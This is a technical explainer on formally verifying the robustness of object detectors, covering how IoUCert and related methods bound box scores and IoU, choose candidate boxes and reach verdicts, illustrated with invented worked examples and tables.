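IoUCert uses branch and bound instead. If the verifier splits the range of t at 0, the score bounds on the darker half are 0.7 to 0.8 for box 1 and 0.55 to 0.65 for box 2. On the lighter half, they are 0.8 to 0.9 for box 1 and 0.65 to 0.75 for box 2. The verifier can eliminate box 2 in both halves because its upper bound is below box 1's lower bound.

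The smaller the lead, the more pieces the verifier needs. If box 1 led by only 0.01, the ranges would stop overlapping only on pieces of t shorter than 0.1, so the verifier would need more than 20 pieces. A single bound on the difference would be enough. That is still manageable for a brightness change. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on the competition's winning tool, describes processing tens of thousands of pieces at once on a graphics card. For pixel-wise noise, verifiers usually split neurons instead.

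But splitting neurons may not remove a false candidate. The formulas for s₁ and s₂ contain no ReLU to split, so the two ranges overlap however long the verifier runs. The same can happen in a real network once the verifier has fixed the sign of every ReLU's input. The network is then linear on that part of the input region, and the score ranges of two boxes can overlap even if the bounds on each score are exact.

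This affects the paper's theorem that IoUCert is complete when combined with a branching framework. The published proof covers the choice of candidates and their bounds, but not how the pieces produced by branching shrink. The theorem seems to need the extra condition that splitting eventually narrows the score ranges. Splitting the inputs does this, but a verifier that splits only neurons would need another step to finish, such as bounding the difference between the remaining candidates.

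### What widens the bounds

Larger perturbations widen the score limits in any network. For networks made only of linear layers, Mao and colleagues give exact formulas. If W₁ to W_L are the weight matrices and every input can change by up to ε, the half-widths of the output ranges are

true: |W_L ⋯ W₁| ε, interval arithmetic: |W_L| ⋯ |W₁| ε,

where the bars replace each entry of a matrix by its absolute value and ε stands for a column with that value in every entry. Both are proportional to ε, so doubling the perturbation doubles every range. Interval arithmetic can give a larger value because it takes absolute values layer by layer, before terms of opposite sign can cancel.

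The gap between the true and computed ranges grows with depth. If a layer turns two values a and b into a + b and a − b, applying it twice gives 2a and 2b, so the true half-width is 2ε, but interval arithmetic gives 4ε. After four layers the true half-width is 4ε and the computed one is 16ε, and after six they are 8ε and 64ε. The computed range is thus two, four and eight times as wide as the true one after two, four and six layers. Mao and colleagues prove that in linear networks with random initial weights, the ratio of the true width to the computed one shrinks exponentially with depth.

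Backward propagation, which IoUCert uses, avoids this loss because it handles linear layers exactly. Its errors come from the straight lines that bound each activation function. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) defines the relaxation error of a ReLU as the area between these lines and the true function. The YOLOv3 models of Brückner and colleagues use LeakyReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small factor instead of replacing them with 0. For a factor of 0.1 and an input between −2 and 5, they calculate an area of 15.75 if the lower line has slope 0.1, as in earlier work, and 6.3 if it has slope 1. They choose slope 1 unless the negative part of the range is longer than the positive part.

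The area grows with the square of the range. If the input can lie between −4 and 10 instead, the smaller area rises from 6.3 to 25.2. A wider range is also more likely to extend to both sides of 0, so more neurons need approximating. According to LeCates and Wu, tighter limits on a neuron's input leave fewer neurons to approximate and a smaller error at each. In a deep network these effects compound, because the errors of one layer widen the input ranges of the next. Doubling ε can therefore more than double the width of the score limits.

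### How the candidate set grows

If every score can move by the same amount w in either direction, the rule keeps exactly those boxes whose original scores lie within 2w of the highest, because a box's upper limit is w above its original score and the highest-scoring box's lower limit is w below its own. In an invented example, a detector has 845 boxes. Four lie near the object and score 0.90, 0.84, 0.75 and 0.60 on the original image. The other 841 lie over background and each score 0.02.

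| Half-width w | L* | Candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.88 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.85 | 2 |
| 0.10 | 0.80 | 3 |
| 0.20 | 0.70 | 4 |
| 0.45 | 0.45 | 845 |

As the score bounds widen, the set of candidate boxes grows slowly at first, adding near-copies around the object. These boxes often fit well, and some may score highest on a slightly altered image. Once L* falls to the upper bound of the background boxes, hundreds of badly placed boxes are added at once. In a real detector, the jump would be less abrupt because the widths of the score bounds vary from box to box and the background scores are spread out. But most boxes have low scores, so a similar rise is likely whenever the bounds become wide enough.

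Raising L* can remove many boxes at once, while lowering the upper limit of one box can remove only that box. This suggests spending extra effort on raising L*. Luna, for example, can search for the slopes of the lower lines that give the tightest limit on a chosen output, and a verifier could concentrate that search on the lower limit of the leading box.

The paper's experiments offer only indirect evidence of this growth. For the SSD model under brightness changes, IoUCert examined 66 pieces for 50 images at ε = 0.01, little more than one per image. At ε = 0.05 it examined 1,192. Wider score limits probably contributed, but wider limits on box positions also force the verifier to split, and the published figures don't separate the two causes.

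### Splitting at once when there are too many candidates

Every candidate needs its own IoU bounds. With hundreds of candidates, computing these bounds is usually wasted effort, because one badly placed box is enough to prevent a proof. Brückner and colleagues describe an optional shortcut in which the verifier counts the candidates first and, if there are more than a fixed number, splits the problem immediately without computing IoU bounds. This limits the time spent checking boxes for each piece of the problem, however many anchor boxes the detector has. They don't recommend a particular cutoff.

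The shortcut can't produce a wrong answer, because the verifier gives no verdict on a piece it skips. It can waste time, though. Suppose 12 nearly identical boxes around a runway all fit it well and the limit is 10 boxes. Checking all 12 would have finished the proof, but the verifier splits the piece and has to propagate bounds again for at least two new pieces.

Whether skipping pays depends on how likely the check is to succeed. Let k be the number of candidates, c the time to bound one candidate's IoU, p the probability that these bounds would settle the piece, and T the time needed to settle it by splitting. Skipping saves k · c and costs p · T on average, so it pays when

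k · c > p · T.

For a large detector, T is large, so a low limit makes sense only if p is very small. Such a small p is plausible for 300 candidates spread across the image but not for 12 around one object, and the count alone doesn't show whether 12 boxes are near-copies or scattered.

A fixed limit on the number of candidates can also keep the search from ending. If 11 boxes tie for the highest score on one image and the limit is 10, every piece that contains this image has too many candidates, however small it is. Exact ties among so many boxes should be rare, but they are possible when scores round to 1. The verifier can avoid an endless search by dropping the limit after a certain number of splits.

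## How the location of each candidate box is bounded

After listing the candidate boxes, the verifier must check how well each one fits the object, as measured by IoU. For a single image, this takes a few lines of arithmetic. Over a perturbation set, the edges of the box can move, so the verifier computes a lower limit on the IoU that holds for every position the box can take. If this limit reaches the threshold, the box is good on every image in the set. The verifier also computes an upper limit, because a box whose upper limit is below the threshold is bad on every image.

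### Why IoU does not suit a linear verifier

Most verifiers are designed to check properties that are linear in the network's outputs, such as "the dog score minus the cat score is positive". *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes VNN-LIB, the field's standard query language, as a subset of a language for linear arithmetic. A query can add outputs and multiply them by fixed numbers, but it cannot multiply one output by another.

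IoU needs more than that. Write x₁ and x₂ for the left and right edges of the predicted box, y₁ and y₂ for its lower and upper edges, and capital letters for the edges of the ground-truth box, which stay fixed. Then

overlap width = max(0, min(x₂, X₂) − max(x₁, X₁))

overlap height = max(0, min(y₂, Y₂) − max(y₁, Y₁))

overlap = overlap width · overlap height

predicted area = (x₂ − x₁) · (y₂ − y₁)

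IoU = overlap / (predicted area + true area − overlap).

The calculation involves four maxima, two minima, two products and a division. The maxima and minima cause little trouble because each compares a variable with a fixed number. For example, max(x₁, X₁) equals X₁ + ReLU(x₁ − X₁), so a verifier can treat it as one more neuron.

The products are harder to bound because linear bound propagation has to enclose every nonlinear step between two linear functions, as Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024) explain in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*. If a box's width w and height h both lie between 8 and 12, one valid lower bound on its area is 8w + 8h − 64. This bound is exact when either side is 8, but at w = h = 12 it gives 128 instead of the true area of 144.

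Splitting a ReLU at 0 removes its error, but no single split does this for a product. Halving the ranges of both w and h cuts the largest error from 16 to 4, and halving them again cuts it to 1, but it never reaches 0. Splitting can still help. Shi and colleagues compute good splitting points in advance and store them in a lookup table. On one network built from sine functions, their method raised the share of instances proved from 4% to 60%.

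### Bounding each operation, or the whole function

Cohen and colleagues, who presented their method at an avionics conference in 2025, first use an existing tool to bound the four coordinates of the box. They then calculate a range for the IoU from these four ranges, and compare two ways of doing this calculation.

For example, the true box spans 0 to 10 horizontally, and the predicted box always has the same top and bottom edges as the true box, so only the left and right edges matter. The centre of the predicted box lies between 4 and 6, and its width between 8 and 12. The left edge is the centre minus half the width, so it lies between 4 − 6 = −2 and 6 − 4 = 2. The right edge lies between 8 and 12.

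The simpler method applies interval arithmetic to one operation after another:

- The overlap is at least 8 − 2 = 6 wide and at most 10 − 0 = 10.
- The predicted box, measured from its edges, is at least 8 − 2 = 6 wide and at most 12 + 2 = 14.
- The union is at least 6 + 10 − 10 = 6 wide and at most 14 + 10 − 6 = 18.
- The IoU is at least 6/18 ≈ 0.33 and at most 10/6 ≈ 1.67.

The upper limit is useless because IoU can never exceed 1. The lower limit is far too low because it combines a box 14 wide with an overlap of only 6. A box 14 wide must run from −2 to 12, so it covers the whole true box. This is the same dependency problem, but it occurs in the last few operations instead of in the network.

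The better method treats IoU as one function and finds its exact lowest and highest values over the four ranges. This works because, as each edge of the candidate box moves inward, IoU rises until the edge meets the corresponding edge of the true box, then falls. Moving the left edge rightward, for example, first removes area outside the true box, which raises the IoU, and then cuts into the overlap, which lowers it.

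The highest IoU therefore occurs when every edge is as close to its true position as its range allows. The lowest occurs when every edge is at one end of its range, which leaves 2⁴ = 16 combinations to try. In the example the height is fixed, so there are only four:

| Left edge | Right edge | IoU |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 6/10 = 0.60 |
| 2 | 12 | 8/12 ≈ 0.67 |
| −2 | 8 | 8/12 ≈ 0.67 |
| −2 | 12 | 10/14 ≈ 0.71 |

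The lower limit rises from 0.33 to 0.6, and the upper limit is now 1. At a threshold of 0.7, the verifier's result is still inconclusive, because the range includes values both above and below the threshold.

But the box that causes the problem cannot occur. A box from 2 to 8 is 6 wide, and the network never predicts a width below 8. For the left edge to reach 2, the centre must be at 6 and the width must be 8, which puts the right edge at 10. The calculation is exact when the edges move independently, so it suits a network that outputs the edges directly. An anchor-based detector outputs a centre and a size instead, so its left and right edges depend on the same two numbers.

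### Adding the threshold test to the network

Elboher and colleagues avoid the division. Their extra layers, described earlier, compute the overlap minus τ times the union, here called z, which is positive exactly when the IoU exceeds the threshold τ. Since the union is the sum of the two areas minus the overlap,

z = (1 + τ) · overlap − τ · (predicted area + true area).

The verifier has to approximate two products for each box, because the overlap and the predicted area are each a product of two variables. The paper's claim that the encoding needs only subtraction and multiplication by numbers known in advance is true of the last layer, where τ is fixed, but not of these two products.

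This problem doesn't prevent verification. Elboher and colleagues run their queries on α,β-CROWN, which now includes a splitting method by Shi and colleagues that handles multiplication and division. Avoiding the division removes one approximation, but the remaining ones still reduce precision.

In the worked example the products disappear because the height is fixed, so areas can be replaced by widths. With a threshold of 0.7,

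z = 1.7 · overlap − 0.7 · (width + 10).

The overlap depends on min(right edge, 10) and max(left edge, 0). Over the ranges in the example, the tightest straight lines on the relevant sides of these two functions give

min(right edge, 10) ≥ 4 + right edge/2

max(left edge, 0) ≤ 1 + left edge/2.

Subtracting them shows that the overlap is at least 3 + width/2. The centre cancels because the verifier has kept the edges as formulas in the centre and the width. Substituting this bound into z gives z ≥ 0.15 · width − 1.9, which is −0.7 at the smallest width of 8, so the first attempt fails.

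The verifier can then split at the two kinks, where the right edge passes 10 and where the left edge passes 0. On each of the four pieces z is linear:

| Position of the predicted box | z | Lower limit |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the true box | width − 7 | 1.0 |
| Sticks out on the left only | 1.7 · centre + 0.15 · width − 7 | 1.0 |
| Sticks out on the right only | 10 − 1.7 · centre + 0.15 · width | 1.0 |
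| Sticks out on both sides | 10 − 0.7 · width | 1.6 |

All four limits are positive, so the box is good. If the height could also vary, z would contain products on every piece, and these splits alone would not make it linear.

Because the extra layers are part of the network, the verifier can carry the bound on z back through all the earlier layers to the pixels, without first reducing each coordinate to a lower and an upper limit. However, the sign of z shows only whether the IoU is above τ, not by how much, and each new threshold needs a new last layer.

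### From offsets to permitted edges

IoUCert also finds the exact extremes of IoU, but it searches over a different set of boxes. Bound propagation gives a lower and an upper limit for each of the four offsets. Brückner and colleagues then work out exactly which box edges these limits allow.

The formulas that turn offsets into a centre and a size are monotone, which means that as an offset grows, the centre or size it controls always moves in the same direction. The smallest and largest offsets therefore give the smallest and largest widths, with no approximation. The width is p · e^t, where p is the width of the anchor box and t is the offset. If the anchor box is 10 wide and t lies between −0.223 and 0.182, the width lies between 8 and 12, as in the example. Enclosing the formulas between straight lines would lose precision because they are nonlinear. For t between −1 and 1, the straight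 upper line gives a width of 1.54p at t = 0, where the true width is p.

Brückner and colleagues prove this property for SSD, YOLOv2 and their version of YOLOv3, which uses

centre = (2σ(t) − 0.5 + column) · cell size

width = (2σ(t))² · anchor width · cell size.

This lets the centre move up to half a cell outside its own cell and limits the width to four times that of the anchor box. Squaring is monotone here because σ is always positive.

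A monotone formula can also be inverted. Given the left and right edges of a box, the verifier can recover its centre and width, and from these the only two offsets that could have produced them. A box is permitted exactly when the recovered offsets lie within their limits. In terms of the edges, this becomes two linear conditions:

2 · smallest centre ≤ x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2 · largest centre

smallest width ≤ x₂ − x₁ ≤ largest width.

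In the example, x₁ + x₂ and x₂ − x₁ must both lie between 8 and 12. The box from 2 to 8 meets the first condition because the sum is 10, but fails the second because the difference is 6.

On a chart with x₁ on one axis and x₂ on the other, independent ranges for the edges form an upright square. The ranges of centre and width form a rectangle turned by 45 degrees, whose corners touch the sides of the square. The square has an area of 4 · 4 = 16 and the rectangle an area of 8. For any ranges of centre and width, the rectangle fills at most half of the square. So at least half of the combinations of left and right edges that independent ranges allow can never occur, and the same applies to the lower and upper edges.

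### Why 169 points are enough

The tilted rectangle contains infinitely many boxes, but the lowest and highest IoU must occur at one of a few points. Brückner and colleagues prove this by checking where a small move could still lower or raise the IoU.

Inside the rectangle, each edge can move slightly in either direction. If the left edge is not aligned with the true left edge, moving it one way raises the IoU and moving it the other way lowers it, so the box has neither the lowest nor the highest IoU. The same is true of the right edge. The lowest or highest IoU can therefore occur inside the rectangle only where both edges match the true box.

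On two sides of the rectangle, the width is fixed at a limit, so the box can only slide. Sliding doesn't change the IoU while the box stays inside the true box horizontally or covers its full width. In other positions, sliding one way raises the IoU and sliding the other way lowers it. On the other two sides, the centre is fixed at a limit, so the box can only grow or shrink around it. The derivatives show that the IoU only rises, only falls or stays constant on each stretch between points where an edge of the box passes an edge of the true box. The highest and lowest IoU on each stretch are therefore at its ends.

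This gives 13 points to check for the horizontal edges:

- the four corners of the tilted rectangle;
- the eight points where the lines through its four sides cross the positions of the two true edges;
- the point where both predicted edges match the true ones.

The lower and upper edges have their own tilted rectangle with another 13 points. IoU depends on all four edges, so the verifier must combine each horizontal point with each vertical one, giving 13 × 13 = 169 combinations for every candidate, whatever the detector or image size. It skips any point that violates the conditions, such as a perfect match that the box cannot reach, and computes the IoU at the rest.

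The argument from derivatives applies only where the boxes overlap, because the IoU is 0 everywhere else. If a permitted box can miss the object altogether, the lowest IoU is 0, and at least one corner also gives a box that misses the object, so the 169 points cover this case too.

The printed algorithm has a mistake in this step. It starts the lower limit at 0 and the upper limit at 1 and changes them only when a point lies outside them, so it would return 0 to 1 for every box. The lower limit should start at 1 and the upper limit at 0, and the algorithm should compare every point with both. The paper's measurements show much narrower ranges, which suggests that the software does this correctly.

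In the example the eight crossings coincide with the corners, so there are only five different points:

| Left edge | Right edge | Centre | Width | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 4 | 8 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 10 | 6 | 8 | 0.80 |
| −2 | 10 | 4 | 12 | 0.83 |
| 0 | 12 | 6 | 12 | 0.83 |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 10 | 1.00 |

The IoU never falls below 0.8, so at a threshold of 0.7 the verifier has proved that the box is good without further bound propagation or splitting.

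The difference grows when the height varies too. Suppose the true box is a square from 0 to 10 in both directions, and the vertical centre and height have the same ranges as the horizontal centre and width. The lower limits on the IoU are then:

| Method | Height exact | Height varies too |
|---|---|---|
| Each operation separately | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Exact extremes, independent edges | 0.60 | 0.36 |
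| Exact extremes, permitted centres and sizes | 0.80 | 0.64 |

With independent edges, the verifier now fails even at the common threshold of 0.5, although every permitted box passes it comfortably.

Splitting can compensate for looser limits. If the verifier could halve the ranges of both the centre and the width in the first example, treating the edges as independent would give lower limits of 0.70, 0.70, 0.75 and 0.75 on the four pieces, just enough for a threshold of 0.7. In practice, the verifier splits images or neurons instead of box widths, so it may need more pieces. Checking 169 points takes longer than the method of Cohen and colleagues, so it saves time overall only if it avoids enough splitting.

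### What exact IoU limits leave out

Brückner and colleagues call their IoU limits optimal, which is true for the given limits on the offsets. However, bound propagation may have made the offset limits too wide, and no calculation at this stage can correct that.

The calculation also lets the four offsets vary independently, although they depend on the same pixels. Suppose that in the square example the predicted box became taller as it became narrower, so that its width and height always added up to 20. The lowest IoU would then be about 0.68. IoUCert would still report 0.64, because its calculation also includes a box 8 wide and 8 high.

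A more serious loss comes from ignoring the scores. IoUCert computes each candidate's IoU range only from the limits on that box's offsets, without using the box's own score or the position of any other box. The range therefore includes IoU values from images on which the box cannot have the top score. In the earlier brightness example, even an exact calculation would give box B an IoU range of 0.4 to 0.8, although its IoU is above 0.7 whenever it has the top score.

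The extra layers of Elboher and colleagues could in principle keep this connection, because a verifier can carry a formula that combines z with a difference between two scores back to the pixels. Elboher and colleagues don't use the layers this way because their networks predict only one box. For a detector with many boxes, the products for every candidate would have to be built into the network, and the verifier would have to approximate each one. IoUCert avoids this by treating the boxes one at a time.

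## How the checks on candidate boxes become a verdict

The verifier now has a list of candidate boxes, with limits on each box's score, IoU and class scores. It uses these limits to return a verdict of "robust", "not robust" or "unknown".

### The rule

IoUCert, the verifier by Brückner and colleagues, applies three tests. In the table, L* is again the highest lower limit on any box's score.

| Test | "Robust" needs all of these | "Not robust" needs any one of these |
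|---|---|---|
| IoU | every candidate's lower IoU limit reaches the IoU threshold | every candidate's upper IoU limit is below the threshold |
| Score | L* reaches the score threshold | every upper score limit is below the threshold |
| Class | every candidate has the right class | every candidate has a wrong class |

In all other cases the verdict is "unknown".

The rule works because the top-scoring box on any image is one of the candidates. If every candidate has the right class and meets the IoU threshold, the top-scoring box does too. It also scores at least L*, because the box that supplies L* never scores lower. Likewise, if every candidate always misses the IoU threshold, the detector fails on every image.

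The paper's text describes the score test slightly differently from its pseudocode, requiring the "minimum confidence score" to meet the threshold. If this means the lowest of all the candidates' lower limits, the test is stricter than necessary. In the paper's example of two overlapping score ranges, one candidate can drop to 0.5, but the top score is never below 0.7, so a threshold of 0.6 is safe. The pseudocode uses the highest of the lower limits, which gives the right answer here.

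The conditions for "not robust" miss one case in which the detector is certain to fail. Suppose box A has the right class but always lies over the background, and box B, the only other candidate, fits the object but always has the wrong class. The detector is wrong whichever box it picks. But B passes the IoU test and A passes the class test, so no single test fails for both boxes and the verdict is "unknown". A verifier could avoid this by testing the candidates one at a time and answering "not robust" if each fails at least one test. The omission can cause extra work but not a wrong verdict.

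### Two meanings of "disagree"

The pseudocode lists "disagree", a condition on the predicted class, under "not robust" but doesn't define it. The condition could mean that the candidates disagree with the true class or with one another. The paper's text supports the meaning in the table, where the verdict is "not robust" if every candidate's class differs from the true one, and "unknown" if the candidates don't agree on a single class.

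The other meaning would produce false alarms. In an earlier example, box 2 stayed on the candidate list although box 1 always outscored it. If box 1 is a correct "dog" and box 2 an incorrect "cat", the candidates disagree, but the detector always returns "dog". Under the other meaning, a verifier would still report "not robust".

The text still allows two verdicts in one case. Suppose the true class is "dog" and the candidate boxes are labelled "cat" and "horse". The verdict could be "not robust" because both labels are wrong, or "unknown" because they don't agree on a single class. "Not robust" is correct, since the detector fails whichever box it selects. The pseudocode returns this verdict if "disagree" means disagreement with the true class, because it checks for "not robust" before defaulting to "unknown".

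### Why the whole perturbation set never gives "not robust"

Verification normally starts from an image that the detector gets right. Because the perturbation set includes this image, the limits over the whole set can never meet the conditions for "not robust", however badly the detector does on other images in the set.

Call the original image x₀ and its top-scoring box i. The perturbation set contains x₀, because a change of size zero is allowed. It follows that:

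- Box i is a candidate, because the selection rule keeps every box that has the top score on some image.
- The upper IoU limit of box i is at least its IoU on x₀, which reaches the threshold.
- The upper score limit of box i is at least its score on x₀, which also reaches the threshold.
- Box i has the right class on x₀, so no valid limits can show that its class is always wrong.

All three conditions for "not robust" therefore fail, and the verdict is "robust" or "unknown". The same argument applies to any smaller piece that contains an image the detector gets right, so limits alone can establish "not robust" only on a piece where every image fails.

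The verifier can also run the detector on individual images, and a single failing image is enough for "not robust".

IoUCert's published results suggest that it does this. For the YOLOv2 model and the largest brightness change, ε = 1.0, it returned "not robust" for all 50 images and examined 50 pieces in total, so it never split. At ε = 0.01 it proved all 50 robust, so the detector gets the original images right. Assuming that both runs used the same images, limits over the whole set cannot have produced the "not robust" verdicts, so the verifier must have found particular images that fail.

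### Pieces that contain no image

When a verifier splits on neurons, it fixes the sign of each neuron's input without checking that any image produces that combination of signs. A resulting piece may therefore contain no images, even if every image in it seems to fail.

In a constructed example, t runs from −0.3 to 0.3 and a box's IoU is

0.5 + ReLU(t + 0.1) + ReLU(0.1 − t).

The IoU is lowest, at 0.7, when t is between −0.1 and 0.1, so a threshold of 0.6 is safe. Splitting both neurons gives four pieces. The piece where both inputs are negative is empty, because t would have to be below −0.1 and above 0.1 at the same time. Both ReLUs would output 0 there, and the IoU would be 0.5. If this is the only candidate box, its upper IoU limit on that piece is below the threshold, and the rule still gives "not robust".

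Empty pieces can also prevent a proof. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) shows this with a network that computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) for x between −1 and 1. The output is always 0, and the property to prove is that it is never negative. Splitting the two neurons gives four pieces, two of them empty. On each empty piece, the verifier treats one ReLU as 0 and the other as x, so it computes an output range of −1 to 1. The proof then fails, although the property is true, because no neuron is left to split.

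Xu and colleagues prove that branch and bound with this kind of bound propagation is incomplete unless the verifier checks for empty pieces. Once every neuron's sign is fixed, the network is linear, and each sign becomes a linear condition on the input. Solving a linear program, a standard optimisation problem with efficient solvers, then shows whether any input meets all the conditions or the piece is empty. This is slow compared with bound propagation, so their tool does it only when the search is stuck or, in their experiments, when 12,000 pieces are still undecided.

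IoUCert's rule uses only the limits, so the surrounding verifier has to do this check. A simpler safeguard for a "not robust" verdict is to find one image in the piece and run the detector on it.

### Two good boxes that need four pieces

When the verdict on the whole set is "unknown", the verifier splits the set and applies the rule to each piece.

In a made-up example with two boxes of the right class, a parameter t, which runs from −1 to 1, measures how far an image is darkened or lightened. The IoU threshold is 0.6 and the score threshold is 0.5.

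| Box | Score | IoU |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 + 0.15t | 0.7 + 0.2t |
| B | 0.75 − 0.10t | 0.7 − 0.2t |

Box A has the top score when t is positive, and box B has it when t is negative. In both cases, the top-scoring box has an IoU above 0.7. At t = 0 the boxes tie, and both have an IoU of exactly 0.7. The detector is therefore robust, because the IoU always exceeds the required threshold by at least 0.1.

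Over the whole range, A scores between 0.60 and 0.90 and B between 0.65 and 0.85. L* is 0.65, so both are candidates. Each has an IoU between 0.5 and 0.9, which includes values on both sides of the threshold, so the verdict is "unknown".

Splitting at t = 0 isn't enough. For t between −1 and 0, A scores at most 0.75 and B at least 0.75. Because of the tie at t = 0, the rule has to keep A, whose IoU can be as low as 0.5 in this half. The other half has the same problem with the boxes exchanged. Splitting each half again gives four pieces:

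| Range of t | Score of A | Score of B | Candidates | Lowest IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to −0.5 | 0.60 to 0.675 | 0.80 to 0.85 | B | 0.8 |
| −0.5 to 0 | 0.675 to 0.75 | 0.75 to 0.80 | A and B | 0.6 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.75 to 0.825 | 0.70 to 0.75 | A and B | 0.6 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.825 to 0.90 | 0.65 to 0.70 | A | 0.8 |

All four pieces are robust. In the outer pieces, the verifier drops the badly fitting box from the candidate list because the other box always outscores it. In the inner pieces, both boxes remain candidates, but both always fit well enough to pass. The pieces only need to be small enough that, within each one, every box is either always outscored or always fits well enough, so the verifier never has to work out exactly where the higher-scoring box changes.

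### What "unknown" can hide

If we exchange the two IoU formulas and keep the scores unchanged, the detector is no longer robust. Box A then has an IoU of 0.7 − 0.2t, and box B has an IoU of 0.7 + 0.2t. At t = 1, the detector selects A, which has a score of 0.90, but A's IoU is 0.5, which is below the threshold.

Yet the limits over the whole range are the same as before. A scores between 0.60 and 0.90, B scores between 0.65 and 0.85, and both IoUs lie between 0.5 and 0.9. A verifier that uses only these limits can't distinguish the two detectors, so it must return "unknown" for both.

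The "unknown" has a different cause in each case. The second detector does fail, but the verifier hasn't yet found an image that shows it. Running the detector at t = 1 would show the failure immediately. Splitting takes longer. For t between 0.5 and 1, A is the only candidate, but its IoU lies between 0.5 and 0.6, and 0.6 still passes. It takes a further split at 0.75 to produce a piece on which every image fails.

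No failing image exists for the original detector, but the verdict is "unknown" because the limits don't record which box wins on which images. The limits include A's low IoU at t = −1, where A cannot win. This happens even though every limit in the example is exact. Loose bounds from the network would make the problem worse by widening every range.

Knowing the exact minimum of every classifier margin is always enough to reach a verdict without splitting, but a detector's verdict can still be "unknown" with exact limits on every score and every IoU. Better bound propagation can therefore remove some of a detector's "unknown" verdicts, but the rest need splitting or a check that handles score and IoU together.

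### When splitting is certain to finish

The published proof that IoUCert is complete when used with branching leaves out how the pieces shrink. A short argument supplies that step for detectors that are robust with some margin.

Suppose that on every image, each box either scores at least δ below the highest score or passes all its tests by at least δ. We split the perturbation set into pieces until every computed range of a score, an IoU or a difference between class scores is at most η wide, where η is less than δ/2. We then consider any image in one of these pieces, and any box.

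- If the box trails on that image, the leader's lower limit is at most η below its score there, and the trailing box's upper limit is at most η above its own. The gap between the two limits is at least δ − 2η, which is positive, so the rule discards the trailing box.
- If the box passes its tests by δ, its lower limits are at most η below the values on that image, so they still pass.

Every remaining candidate therefore passes. The leading box on that image must pass its tests by a margin of δ, so L* reaches the score threshold too, and the piece is robust. In the two-box example, δ is about 0.056, and this argument guarantees a proof with 15 equal pieces. That number allows for the worst case, and four pieces were enough in this example.

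The margin is necessary. Raising the IoU threshold in the two-box example leaves less room around the tie at t = 0, where both boxes have an IoU of 0.7:

| IoU threshold | Pieces needed when halving |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | 4 |
| 0.65 | 6 |
| 0.69 | 12 |
| 0.70 | no number is enough |

At a threshold of exactly 0.70 the detector is still robust, because the winner's IoU never falls below 0.70. But every piece of nonzero width that contains t = 0 also contains images on which the losing box has an IoU below 0.70, and the tie keeps that box on the candidate list. The verifier would therefore keep halving pieces forever, so the completeness claim needs an exception for ties and for values exactly at a threshold. The exception matters little in practice, since a detector that passes with no margin can hardly be relied on. Near-ties matter more, because the verifier needs more pieces to resolve them.

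The argument also assumes that splitting narrows the ranges, which is certain only when the verifier splits the inputs. Another problem is that splitting neurons with smooth functions such as σ doesn't make the network linear, as *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) points out. The σ in YOLO's box formulas isn't an obstacle, because IoUCert applies it exactly, after the last layer.

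### Why time limits leave cases open

Even when the search is guaranteed to end, it can take a long time. Verifiers avoid checking most of the 2ᴺ combinations of signs that N ReLUs allow because, as *Learning to Split* (2025) explains, tighter bounds after each split often fix the signs of other neurons without further splitting. But many branches can still remain. Xu and colleagues tested their tool on a small image classifier with 3,172 ReLUs, checking in each problem only whether one particular wrong class could win. On the problems that were hardest for an older tool, theirs created almost 97,000 branches on average, and 13% of the problems were still unsolved after an hour.

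Detectors give a verifier more reasons to split a query into pieces, because the higher-ranked of two boxes can change even where the network is linear. A single undecided piece keeps the overall verdict at "unknown". Brückner and colleagues stop each query after 1,800 seconds.

Work done before the limit may still be useful. If the verifier has proved three of the four pieces in the two-box example, it has shown that the detector is robust for three quarters of the brightness range, and an engineer could use that result directly. If the verifier splits on neurons instead, the proved part is harder to interpret, because it consists of the images that give certain neurons certain signs.

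### Checking score and IoU together

The verifier can handle the two-box example without splitting if it checks whether any image makes a box both win and fit badly. Box A wins only if t ≥ 0 and has an IoU below 0.6 only if t < −0.5, so no t satisfies both conditions. For box B, the conditions are t ≤ 0 and t > 0.5, which also exclude each other. These two small checks are therefore enough to prove robustness over the whole range.

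A study of a related task gives some idea of how much separate checks can lose. Keypoint detectors locate marked points on an object, such as the nose and wingtips of an aeroplane. In *From Decoupled to Coupled*, Luo and Liu (2026) verify a network that finds 23 points on a parked aeroplane, from which another program calculates its position and orientation. The error that matters is the one in this final result, which depends on all the points together. An error in one point may be harmless if the others are accurate or if their errors cancel it.

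*Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier method that checks the points separately, because the available verification tools could not handle dependencies between them. The method gives each point its own error limits, chosen so that the final result stays acceptable even if every point is at its limit.

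Luo and Liu use two points on an image of 3 × 3 pixels to show how many acceptable results the separate limits reject. One point belongs in the centre and the other in the top-left corner. The sum of their vertical and horizontal errors must lie between −1 and 1. If the central point moves one pixel up and one left, and the corner point moves one down and one right, the errors add up to 0 and the result is acceptable. Of the 81 possible combinations of positions within the image, 30 are acceptable. The separate limits allow only three of these, in which the central point stays in place or moves one pixel sideways and the corner point doesn't move.

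For the joint check, Luo and Liu compute a set that contains every output the network can produce, then use a solver to search it for an output whose points break the joint limit. If there is none, the network is robust. Otherwise the verdict is "unknown", because the set may include outputs that the network never produces. Before calling the solver, they discard any pixel whose upper limit is no higher than another pixel's lower limit, since it can't be the maximum. In the easier cases, this reduces the number of yes-or-no variables from about 94,000 to about 50. IoUCert selects candidate boxes by almost the same comparison.

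They compared both methods on 200 photographs, to which they added objects such as people and vehicles. At a tolerance of α = 1, the orientation may be wrong by up to 10 degrees about each axis and the position by up to 4, 4 and 20 metres along the three axes. Smaller values of α shrink all these limits in proportion. The results for one added object that doesn't overlap the aeroplane are:

| Tolerance α | Passed random tests | Proved jointly | Proved separately |
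|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 99.5% | 47.5% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 99.0% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 100% | 71.6% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 88.7% | 10.3% | 0% |

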